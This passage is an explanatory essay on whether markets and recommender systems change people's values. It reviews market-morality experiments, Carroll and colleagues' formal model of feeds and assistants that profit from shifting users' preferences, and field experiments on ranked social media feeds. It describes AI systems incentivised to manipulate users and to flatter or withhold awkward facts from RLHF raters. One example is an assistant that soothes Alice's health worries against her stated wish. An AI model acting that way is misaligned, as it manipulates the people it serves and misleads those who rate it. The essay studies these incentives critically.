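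This comes closer than a laboratory market to showing a difference in values, and satisfies Bowles's test, because the dice game involved no buying or selling. It is less certain that the market economy caused the honesty, since people who deal honestly with strangers may be more likely to take jobs that involve them. Agneman tried to address this with instrumental variables, a method that uses only the differences in market participation due to some outside factor. The estimates were in the same direction but too imprecise to rule out no effect (p = 0.26 for diet and 0.12 for employment). The headline of Marginal Revolution's *The Invisible Hand Increases Trust, Cooperation, and Universal Moral Action* (2022) is therefore too strong. The blog post also describes an Italian experiment by Baldassarri, but its finding that people returned letters at high rates in areas where market exchange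 was dominant is also a correlation.

In a March 2025 article for the IMF, Enke wrote that exposure to markets plays a critical role in shaping moral values and that kinship is another major influence. He cited a growing body of research on societies' historical exposure to trade. The case for a lasting effect still relies heavily on comparisons of this kind, in which researchers neither assigned people to markets nor tracked how their values changed.

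### Trading away a mouse's life

Laboratory experiments can test how markets affect moral values by assigning people to a market. In a 2013 experiment in Bonn, Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered participants a choice between receiving €10 and saving a mouse's life. The mice were surplus from animal research, and laboratories would otherwise have killed them. Of 124 people who decided alone, 46% took the money. In the market version, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. Of 36 sellers, 72% were willing to let the mouse die for €10 or less. The difference appeared to support Falk and Szech's conclusion that market interaction tends to lower moral values.

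But the people who decided alone did so once, while the buyers and sellers bargained over ten rounds. Falk and Szech classified each seller by the lowest price they would take in any round. This matters because someone with an independent 10% chance of giving in during each round has a 65% chance of giving in at least once in ten.

Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2023), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the market from the repetition. Participants in Zurich could take part of a 20-franc sum, or leave it and have the experimenters donate 60 francs towards surgery for a leprosy patient in India. In a separate group, 61 of 62 people expected most others to judge that taking the money was socially inappropriate, so the choice did have moral weight. Some participants decided alone and others bargained in pairs, and within each arrangement some did so once and others ten times.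 The 2020 working paper by Bartling and colleagues reports the share of people willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less:

| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Comparing the top left figure with the bottom right reproduces Falk and Szech's result almost exactly. But the market made no significant difference when the number of rounds was held constant. Repetition did make a difference, and not only because it gave people more chances to give in. Even when Bartling and colleagues classified participants by their typical price over ten rounds instead of their lowest, about 57% were willing to take 10 francs or less, whether they decided alone or in the market.

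Standards did not decline steadily over the ten rounds either. Among people who decided alone ten times, about four in ten named the same price every time, while the others' prices rose and fell. Of those others, 90% would give up the donation for 10 francs or less if judged by their lowest price, but only 42% would if judged by their highest, about the same share as among people who decided once. This looks more like inconsistent conduct than a lost value. They seem to have kept to a standard in some rounds and excused themselves in others, perhaps because one good deed felt like permission for a lapse.

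The result does not rule out that markets sometimes erode morals, as Bartling and colleagues acknowledge. The gap between 69.4% and 74.5% could easily be chance, but a rough 95% confidence interval calculated from the underlying counts runs from 7 percentage points in favour of the market to 17 points against it, so a moderate harmful effect is still possible.

*Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) reports a later experiment that did find a market effect. In Amsterdam, groups of five buyers and five sellers traded with one another, and each trade cancelled a €1.50 donation for measles vaccines. A comparison group made individual decisions as many times as the traders traded, which dealt with the flaw in the mouse experiment. Over four rounds, 59% of people deciding alone gave up a donation at least once for €1.50 or less, compared with 89% in a market where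 each person could trade one unit. The researchers had not registered this comparison in advance, and the gap in the first round alone was smaller and less certain. The Zurich markets had only two people each, which may partly explain why the results differ.

Ziegler and colleagues also varied how many units each person could trade. Groups traded 78% of what purely selfish traders would have when each person could trade up to three units, and 99% when any one person could serve the whole market. On the last units, the buyer and seller had only 20 cents to share, while the trade cost the charity €1.50.

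Most people joined in, including 72% of those who had put an above-average value on the donations beforehand, although a few ruthless traders could have produced this outcome by themselves. Those who joined in apparently reasoned that somebody else would make the trade if they did not. Traders became more active when the experimenters led them to believe that many others were active.

Participants did not come to think the trading was acceptable. After trading, those in all three markets rated cancelling a donation for €1 as at best "somewhat socially inappropriate", with no significant difference between the markets. They judged it slightly less harshly when it was done in a market than when it was done alone. Individuals' valuations of the donations before and after trading had a correlation of 0.90, but the correlation could also be high if everyone's valuation had fallen by the same amount,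 so the ratings are better evidence of whether views changed. The ratings suggest that people in the unrestricted market largely still accepted the norm even as they broke it.

In a large and varied sample of Germans, Riehm, Fugger and colleagues (2020) found that most participants refused to trade when trading did real harm. Many of the others based their decision on what other people did.

### From prices to personalised technology

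These results are too varied to show that markets generally corrupt or civilise people. Greenlanders who lived by trade were honest with strangers, while students in Amsterdam cancelled vaccine donations for a few cents. The findings are compatible because being honest with a stranger is different from refusing a deal that harms somebody outside it. Institutional details also matter. In Amsterdam, lifting the limit on how much each person could trade removed nearly all restraint, even though the goods and the prevailing norm were the same.

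Whether markets improve moral values also depends on which values one considers better. Enke's measure of universalism rises when a society's tales mention fairness and tolerance more often, but also when they mention family and obedience less often. Someone who puts loyalty to kin first could accept Enke's finding and still see the change as corruption.

Applying this evidence to feeds and chatbots requires further caution. The fine in Haifa was the same for every parent and was posted on the noticeboard, whereas Ruth's feed is personal to her and charges her nothing per video. None of these experiments included a system that learned about each participant, and they measured honesty, generosity and harm to others rather than tastes and opinions.

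Some of the mechanisms could still operate online. A visible count of likes might lead people to see their posts as bids for approval rather than remarks to friends, much as the fine may have changed what lateness meant to parents. Someone who forwards a cruel rumour can tell themselves that it would have spread anyway. These are hypotheses about technology, and the market experiments cannot establish the size or direction of such effects.

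The correction by Bartling and colleagues is useful for research on technology. People open an app many times a day. A researcher who compared months of scrolling with a single choice made outside the app could easily mistake the effect of repetition for an effect of how the app ranks content. A fair test would keep the amount of use the same and vary only the ranking.

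## Why optimising for engagement or approval can reward changing the user

A company that trains software on its users' reactions can raise the software's scores in two ways. The software can find what people already like, or it can change people so that they react better to what it offers. Suppose Ruth watches a football clip for two minutes on average, while people who have become keen on bicycle restoration watch each restoration video for six. The first few restoration videos bore her and reduce her watch time. But if they also make her keen on restoration, a feed trained to maximise her watch time over a month will score higher by showing them. Nobody at the company has to intend this or know about it, because training reinforces whatever sequences of videos led to more watch time, whether they matched Ruth's taste or changed it.

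In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated feeds that shift their users' preferences and tried to penalise the shifts. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) developed a general theory in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Stuart Russell, a co-author of both papers, had warned in 2019 that a system built to satisfy people's future preferences would try to make those preferences easier to satisfy.

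### A decision model with a changeable user

In reinforcement learning, software learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Researchers usually model this as a Markov decision process, in which the system at each step takes an action in its current state, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy earns the highest expected total reward over the horizon, which is the number of steps that count. The function that assigns the rewards never changes, so preferences are exogenous in this model, much as they usually are in economics.

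Carroll and colleagues dropped that assumption. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) has five parts, written M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

- S is the set of possible states of the world outside the user, such as which videos are available.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the user could be in. Each one, θ, includes anything that affects how the user evaluates what happens.
- A is the set of actions open to the system, such as showing a particular video.
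- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) is the probability of each next state of the world and of the user, given the present states and the system's action.
- R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) is the reward that a user in cognitive state θ would assign to that step.

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the transition function T describes how actions change the world. Here it also describes how they change the user who does the scoring.

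A person's cognitive state, θ, includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because the methods engineers use to learn rewards from clicks and ratings cannot cleanly separate them. When the chatbot changed Ruth's mind about ambulances and cycle lanes, it changed her θ without changing what she wanted. Carroll and colleagues think a change of belief should generally not count as a change in the reward function, but they doubt anyone can fully separate the two in practice.

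If Ruth would give a bicycle video 2 points in January and 8 in December, showing it to her once has two possible rewards. An engineer could make θ part of the state, which turns the problem into an ordinary Markov decision process, but would still have to decide which of the two scores to count towards the total. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous when no policy is best under every reward function the user could come to have. Economists face the same difficulty when they try to judge Ruth's feed by both her January and December rankings.

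Influence also needs a comparison, since people change anyway. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with an inaction policy, π_noop, which always takes an action that does nothing. Write ξ^θ for the series of cognitive states θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on that a person passes through. A policy π influences the person if

P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop)

A policy influences a person if it makes some course of their development more or less likely than it would have been without the system. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy under it influences the person. If even one optimal policy does not, the objective creates no such incentive, because the system could score just as well without influencing anyone. This definition of influence depends on what counts as inaction, which is open to dispute because a feed always has to show something.

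This definition includes side effects. If engineers reward a feed solely for being unpredictable, and unpredictable feeds happen to make people restless, the objective creates an influence incentive even though it does not mention users. Under earlier definitions by Tom Everitt and colleagues, such an incentive exists only if the system would gain from controlling the person's state, so the restlessness would count as an accident. Carroll and colleagues preferred the broader definition because they doubted that accidental influence is reliably less harmful.

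### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example by Carroll and colleagues, a system can either expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his old self if the system then does nothing for a step. His evaluation of each action depends on which state he is in:

| | System exposes him | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
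| Bob as he was | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the system's reward at each step is Bob's evaluation at that moment. If it exposes him from the start, it loses 100 on the first step, while he is still his old self, and gains 100 on every later step. Over H steps the total is

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

Inaction earns 10H over H steps. Over two steps, it earns 20 and exposure earns 0. But over three steps exposure earns 100 to inaction's 30, and over ten it earns 800 to inaction's 100. For any horizon longer than two steps, the highest-scoring policy therefore turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, which he would have hated at the outset. His original self would score ten steps of exposure at −1,000.

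Influence can also work through habit rather than persuasion. Carroll and colleagues adapt *Overcooked*, a video game about running a kitchen, so that players enjoy a task more each time they do it. A player's liking for carrying onions, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves halfway towards 1 with each onion delivered, so it goes from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who likes carrying onions has more to enjoy. A robot partner that maximises the player's enjoyment can therefore increase it by standing in front of the plates until the player gives up and carries onions. Bowles's evidence that people's work shapes what they value elsewhere suggests that such habits are not confined to games.

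The sum makes sense only if 100 points from the original Bob can cancel 100 points from the converted Bob, and clicks and ratings do not guarantee that the two are on the same scale. Letting the original Bob state his objection more strongly would not help, since the converted Bob could raise his own numbers in reply. Someone who thinks that only present experience matters could still accept the result, because if the numbers are right, Bob is far happier as a conspiracy theorist and the change may have benefited him.

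Adding up momentary evaluations can even favour influence that the person opposes in every state. In another example, the person's first self gives inaction 5 points and influence 0, while the influenced self gives them 25 and 20, so both selves would rather be left alone. Over three steps, influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, while leaving them alone throughout earns 15. The total is higher only because the influenced self gives both options higher scores.

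The same mathematics can describe influence that many people would welcome. Diana is scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She values a nudge at −100 while tired and at 100 once energised, and all the other numbers match Bob's as well. The model can therefore show that an objective rewards influence, but not whether that influence is bad. Anyone who wants the trainer to nudge Diana and the feed to leave Bob alone must rely on something outside the table, such as a view about health or truth.

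### Whose evaluation should count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in which of a person's evaluations they use. Two further examples bring out the differences.

Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, has always wanted to be a poet more than anything else, though being one would not make him happy. His AI assistant could motivate him to start. Once he is living as a poet, he dislikes it and rates each further step −10.

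The other example concerns a reader who trusts a news feed. Clickbait scores higher than ordinary news at first, but it leaves the reader disillusioned with the feed. To use invented numbers, a trusting reader might give 5 points to ordinary news and 7 to clickbait, while a disillusioned one gives no more than 2 to anything.

The table sets out what the best policy does under each objective.

| Objective | Evaluation that counts | Derek | News reader | Main weakness |
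|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The user's at each step | Leaves him alone | Ordinary news, then clickbait at the last step | Makes Bob a conspiracy theorist |
| Final | The user's at the end, applied to every step | Makes him a poet until the last step | Ordinary news | Ignores all the user's earlier objections |
| Initial | The user's at the start, applied to every step | Makes him a poet | Clickbait | Can lock in the user's first outlook |
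| Natural shifts | Those the user would have had without the system | Makes him a poet | Clickbait | Cannot help users develop better judgement than they would have had anyway |
| Constrained real-time | The user's at each step, with influence forbidden | Leaves him alone | Ordinary news | Forbids beneficial influence too |
| Myopic | The user's at this step, ignoring the future | Makes him a poet | Clickbait while the reader is trusting | Overlooks later costs |
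| Privileged | One that the designer selects | Makes him a poet if his ambitious self counts | Clickbait if the trusting reader counts | Somebody has to select it |
| ParetoUD | All those the user could come to have | Leaves him alone | Ordinary news | Often allows only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues match several of these objectives to existing training methods, though the matches depend on simplifying assumptions about what counts as a step and who gives the feedback. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning on clicks resembles the real-time objective, because each click reflects the user's state at that moment. RLHF is closer to the final objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it. Training therefore rewards anything that improves their verdict, including flattery, an authoritative tone or the omission of awkward facts. This creates an incentive to sway annotators,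 and also users once developers train on users' own thumbs-up ratings.

The final objective has some appeal because people often judge better in hindsight, but the system may have shaped that later judgment. Under this objective, influencing Bob is worthwhile even over a single step, because the converted Bob would look back and rate the step 100, while the original Bob would have rated inaction 10.

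Scoring outcomes by the user's initial evaluation removes the system's incentive to turn the user into a more generous judge, but it can still lead to bad outcomes. Derek's ambitious self gives the life of a poet a high score, so the best policy leads him into that life, even though he is unhappy once he is living it. The initial objective can also trap people in their current outlook. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy keeps him one and pulls him back if he starts to doubt. A therapy chatbot trained on a patient's first evaluations could similarly encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that the patient would otherwise have questioned. Asking people for new evaluations from time to time may not help, because a person whose outlook the system has preserved may confirm it.

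Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, extended the worry about lock-in to whole populations. In their model, changing conditions reward some values more than others, and people gradually adapt, with strength w. Each person's AI assistant pulls them back towards its own picture of their values, with strength α, and updates that picture at rate λ. For one person and one assistant, if the best-adapted values move at a steady speed v, the person ends up trailing them by

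lag = v(α + λ) / (λw)

With the default settings in the paper's simulations (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), the lag is 40v, twice what it would be if the assistant had no pull. Raising λ to 0.5 reduces the lag to 24v, so an assistant that updates faster holds people back less. After an extreme shock to the simulated society, people under a strong pull stayed badly adapted and kept using their assistants heavily, because they and their assistants were both out of date.

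Much of this follows from the model's assumptions that assistants pull people towards their past and that some set of values suits the times best. Tomašev and colleagues accept that resisting social change can be a moral necessity, but the model would classify such resistance as maladaptation.

Another approach is to measure satisfaction instead of clicks. *MTRec* (2025) models the user as a decision-maker and estimates a hidden "mental reward", or inner satisfaction, from their behaviour. This could help where people click on things they do not enjoy, but it would not remove the incentive to change users, because a system can also change what satisfies them. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman named Alice who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction learns that soothing her health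 worries works better than nagging her about vegetables. Alice ends up sincerely satisfied, so the assistant would get the top score even if satisfaction were measured perfectly.

Researchers have no way to identify Alice's true preferences and prioritise those instead. They would need either a correct model of every bias in her feedback or a way to put her in an ideal state of mind before asking, and neither is available. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that a single set of true preferences always exists.

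Their most cautious proposal, ParetoUD, lets a system influence the user only through policies that every reward function the user could come to have rates at least as highly as inaction. The system then picks a qualifying policy that cannot be improved for one of the user's possible selves without making another worse off. Taylor, for example, cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all consider staying undecided the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. With Bob and Diana, however, the possible selves disagree so sharply that the system may do nothing at all.

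Kanwal and Tran build on this work, but they would have designers regulate how preferences develop rather than ask which of a person's selves to satisfy. Changes in preferences should remain coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and such that the person could endorse them on reflection. Engineers would still need to define these requirements before applying them, and defining them raises the same disputes about which changes are good.

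### Why a shorter horizon is no general cure

Bob is safe as long as the system looks no more than two steps ahead, which suggests limiting how far ahead systems plan. Theorem 1, the main formal result by Carroll and colleagues, gives this idea some support. In the theorem, a person starts in one of two possible cognitive states and moves permanently to the other only if the system takes a particular action. The outcome of every action is certain, and the reward at each step is the person's evaluation at that time. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward after the change than any policy can earn without it, then every optimal policy makes the change once the planning horizon is long enough.

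This is because changing the user loses a fixed amount of reward once, while the gain recurs at every step. The theorem doesn't cover Bob's case, because he can change back, but the same logic applies. The first exposure scores 110 points less than inaction, and each later step gains 90, so two later steps are enough to make up the loss. The theorem applies equally to good influence. A language tutor whose pupils come to love French after a tedious first month would also be rewarded for changing them if the horizon was long enough.

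Shortening the horizon can therefore remove an incentive, either because the system no longer has time to produce the change or because it no longer has time to benefit from it. But it can also make the system overlook reward it will lose later by influencing the user. With the invented numbers for the news reader, a system that considers only the next item picks clickbait, which scores 7, over ordinary news, which scores 5. A system that considers two items starts with ordinary news, because news followed by clickbait scores 12 in total, while starting with clickbait scores at most 9. If it makes a new plan at every step, it chooses ordinary news every time. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

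Lengthening the horizon to deal with clickbait may, however, reward a system for encouraging addictive use, which takes longer to develop and brings its reward later. In some cases, the incentive to influence users appears and then disappears as the horizon lengthens. In one example by Carroll and colleagues, inaction earns 1 point per step, while influence loses 10 points on each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each step. Influence is best only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A designer who cut the horizon from 20 steps to 10 to remove the incentive for influence would therefore create it.

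It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively optimises. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by predicting how long the user's whole session would last. Such a recommender makes one choice at a time without explicit planning, but the company repeatedly deploys it, records how long sessions last and retrains the predictions on the new records. Each round evaluates the latest policy and then improves on it, as some reinforcement-learning methods do. Carroll and colleagues argue that, with accurate enough predictions, repeated rounds lead to the same policy as explicit long-term optimisation. Real predictions are imperfect and audiences change, so systems in use may fall well short of that policy. Still, a rule restricting explicit planning would miss a system whose long horizon came from the metric it predicts.

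### Estimating and penalising shifts before deployment

The 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues tried a more direct approach, which was to predict how a new feed would change people's preferences and count unwanted changes against it. The method has three steps:

1. Train a model on records of what users saw and what they chose, so that it learns how their preferences tend to move.
2. Use the model to simulate how the same users' preferences would develop under a feed that nobody has deployed yet.
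3. Compare that development with one the designers consider safe.

The paper's main candidate for a safe development is the one users would undergo with a feed that picked items at random, as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. The measure of distance is

D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ^π − xₜ · uₜ^safe]

Here xₜ is the item the user chooses at step t under the new feed, and uₜ^π and uₜ^safe are the user's preferences under that feed and under the safe development. Each product is the value of the item to a person with those preferences. If Ruth picks a bicycle video that is worth 9 points to her under the new feed but would have been worth 4 under the safe development, the feed's penalty is 5 points. There is no penalty for a video she would value equally in both cases.

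Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose preferences lay along a single scale. A feed trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement pushed all the users' preferences towards the same point. A feed that optimised only for the next choice did the same to a lesser degree. Under random recommendations, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction. By the paper's measure, the long-term feed scored 35% worse than the next-choice feed, which scored 40% worse than a feed trained with a penalty for unwanted shifts. The penalised feed still produced engagement, and the learned model predicted the shifts almost as well as a model given the simulation's actual rules.

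The comparison is limited evidence for the penalty, because the penalised feed did well on roughly the measure it was trained to satisfy. The users were simulated, and their preferences changed according to a theory taken from earlier economic work. The method also requires a model of how preferences lead to choices, which for real users has to be assumed. Because the list of safe developments is incomplete, the penalty also applies to changes that people would welcome. For example, a feed that helped Ruth discover string quartets could score as badly as one that got her hooked on arguments.

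The simulations show that someone with good records and a baseline they were willing to defend could test a feed for preference shifts before releasing it. They cannot measure the shifts on any existing platform.

### From an incentive to an effect

An influence incentive exists when the policies that would score best are ones that influence the user. It leads to manipulation of real people only if training finds such a policy, or one close to it, and the policy works on them.

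The system must have some action available that can change people in the relevant way. If no policy can affect a person's development, Carroll and colleagues call the case uninfluenceable, and no objective can create an incentive to influence that person. A feed can only choose among existing items, whereas a chatbot can write a new argument for each user, which probably gives it more routes to influence. The system must also be able to distinguish the situations in which influence increases its reward.

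The training data must connect the system's early actions with the same person's later reactions. If a company treats each of Ruth's clicks as a separate event, the system cannot learn that three dull bicycle videos in March led to hours of viewing in June. According to *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026), the preference-tuning methods now used for language models mostly rely on fixed data. A model trained that way gets no data on how its answers change somebody over several months. The same paper reports that companies increasingly use reinforcement learning in recommendation, search and advertising, where they can collect longer records.

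Simulated users could fill some of the gaps in the records. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, point to a growing body of work that describes optimising language models against simulated users as promising. Developers could train a chatbot this way at length without exposing anyone to it, but the chatbot would learn what sways the simulation, which may not sway real people.

Exploration also matters, because a system cannot learn that a strategy is rewarded unless something like it has been tried. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a small simulation from research on YouTube's recommender. An earlier policy had shown the least rewarding items too often, and a learner trained on its records picked up the same bias and missed the best item. Correcting for how often each item had been shown solved the problem. But such corrections assume that the earlier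 policy gave every relevant action some chance of appearing. If no feed has ever taken users through a particular sequence of videos, a system cannot learn from the records how that sequence affects users.

Exploration can also keep a system from learning the best strategy. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) studied reinforcement learners that send information to a receiver. Continued experimenting could stop them from settling on the most efficient way to communicate, even when sender and receiver had the same interests. If learners can miss an outcome that benefits both sides, they can presumably miss the most profitable manipulation too.

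The length of the horizon determines which kinds of influence increase a system's reward. Clickbait needs almost no planning and affects the next click, so a system is likely to find it early. *RLNVR* (2025), which proposes training language models on real-world reactions, warns that a model trained on engagement alone may learn to write sensational, controversial or clickbait posts. Its remedy is quality constraints, penalties for sameness and human review. A slow change in someone's values is much harder for a training process to find, because the reward arrives late and many other events in the person's life also affect it.

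The published results on YouTube's reinforcement-learning recommender show how little one can infer from the training method alone. According to the survey, the changes to the system moved watch time by less than 1% in live tests. The researchers did not test what happened when the system gave less weight to future rewards, so it is unclear whether considering sequences of videos contributed anything. A small gain in watch time could occur with no change in anyone's preferences, or with large changes in a few people that the average conceals. To distinguish between these possibilities, a test would have to measure what users want before and after, not only how long they watch.

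A system can also change people when it has no incentive to. A feed that picked videos at random would still introduce some users to bicycle restoration, and a few would come to love it. Researchers therefore need separate evidence to establish that a feed changed its users' preferences and that its training objective rewarded changing them.

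## What experiments show about ranked feeds

Researchers test how feeds affect people by randomly giving some users a different ranking and comparing them with users who keep the usual one. The simplest alternative is a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a person follows. Most of the large experiments took place in the United States and concerned politics, so they are better evidence about political opinions, such as Ruth's on cycle lanes, than about tastes, such as her liking for bicycle videos.

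Researchers usually report effects in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much people's scores already vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.1 SD moves a person from the middle to about the 54th percentile, and a shift of 0.03 SD to about the 51st.

### Time spent, and whether people want to spend it

During the 2020 American election, Meta worked with outside academics to alter the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared the default feeds with chronological ones for three months, among more than 20,000 users on each platform. The chronological feed cut time on Facebook by about 21% and on Instagram by about 11%. According to Fortune (2023), the same people spent more time on TikTok, YouTube and other sites, so the change partly moved their attention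 from one company to another.

The chronological feed was healthier than the ranked feed in some ways and less healthy in others. On Facebook, it contained less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But on both platforms it contained more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, whose share of the Facebook feed rose by nearly two percentage points from 2.6%.

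The evidence that ranking affects attention is strong. This experiment was large and recorded use directly, and its result agrees with the company experiments that Cunningham reported. Whether people are glad to have spent the extra time is harder to establish.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 806 users of Twitter (now X) over two weeks in February 2023. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users read all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Overall, they slightly preferred the tweets the ranking chose (by 0.06 SD), but they liked its political tweets less than the chronological political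 tweets (by 0.18 SD). The tweets it chose also expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility to the other political side (0.24 SD). Twitter's own tests had found that this ranking kept people on the service for longer, so for political tweets, time spent was a poor guide to what users said they wanted.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the same tweets, ranked by what users said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Asking people what they want could therefore make feeds both more pleasant and more one-sided, although this ranking had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from. The study recorded reactions to single tweets at one moment, so it cannot show whether anyone's preferences changed.

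*Digital Addiction* (2022) provides evidence that people use such services more than they want to on reflection. The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied about 2,000 American smartphone users and, for three weeks, paid some of them $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments ended, it was still 19 minutes a day lower than in the comparison group, which suggests that cutting down had weakened a habit.

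Other participants received a tool for setting limits on their own future use. Nobody paid them to use it, yet their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. This is fairly direct evidence that many people wanted to use their phones less, since those satisfied with their use would have had no reason to set a limit. Using a model of habits and self-control, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, though that figure depends on the model's assumptions. The experiment did not vary how feeds rank content, so it does not show how much of this unwanted use comes from ranking.

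### Opinions on political issues

Experiments that altered Facebook and Instagram feeds changed what people saw but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on political knowledge, polarization over policy issues or other key attitudes. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan et al., 2023) describes an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users that cut some participants' exposure to like-minded sources by about a third. The cut had no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including belief in false claims. A third experiment, with about 23,000 Facebook users, removed all reshared posts from some participants' feeds for three months. These participants saw far less political news, but their political attitudes did not change, according to Princeton's public affairs school (Princeton SPIA, 2023). They also knew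 less about the news, by about 0.07 standard deviations.

All three experiments took something away from people who had used Facebook's ranking for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, also tested the effect of introducing an algorithm. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to either its algorithmic feed or its chronological one, and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. About a quarter had previously used the chronological feed, so the experiment switched the algorithm on for some users and off for others.

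| | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Share of chosen policy priorities that Republicans stress | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had a negative view of President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
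| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved opinions 0.12 SD in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Switching it off moved the index by 0.02 SD, which could easily be chance. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of switching it off, calculated from the reported p-value, runs from −0.03 to 0.06 SD, so the experiment rules out a reversal as large as the shift from switching it on. After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on answered much like those who had used it all along.

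Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow them. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so these users would keep seeing the activists' posts after turning the algorithm off. The chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had kept it off. However, no group switched the algorithm on and later off again, so the claim that its influence persists is an inference from two different sets of people.

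Those two groups might also react differently. People who choose the chronological feed are older and better educated on average. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but people who want more control over their feeds may also differ in ways the surveys did not measure.

Policy priorities are a ranking, so this is evidence of changed preferences as well as changed beliefs. The evidence is moderately strong. The "switching on" comparison covers 1,206 people on one platform over one summer, and the effect seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents. Another platform's feed ranking might shift opinion in the opposite direction or not at all.

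### Feelings about the opposing party

Many critics of feeds worry more about affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one, than about opinions. Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on affective polarization. Gauthier and colleagues found none either, whether people switched the algorithm on or off.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports two other experiments that did shift these feelings by reordering posts according to their content. The study recruited 1,256 users of X in the summer of 2024. A browser extension used a language model to find posts in each person's feed that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. After three days of normal use, for a week it moved these posts down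 for some users and added more of them for others. Users who saw fewer rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than a comparison group did, and users who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. Both 95% confidence intervals nearly reach zero (0.15 to 4.06 and −4.79 to −0.17).

The two effects were nearly equal and opposite, although the first treatment cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% and the second raised it by only 23%. Perhaps the added posts had an unusually strong effect, or perhaps the estimates are too imprecise to compare. Users who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger while scrolling, by 5 points out of 100, but the survey after the experiment showed no detectable effect on emotions.

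*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a later and longer test. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied one of five alternative rankings to the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of some of the 9,386 American participants, while the rest kept the platforms' own rankings. One alternative moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up and insulting ones down, and another added posts from 95 credible news sources of varied political leanings. Taken together, the five reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between participants' warmth towards their own party and towards the other party narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100, partly because they became cooler towards their own.

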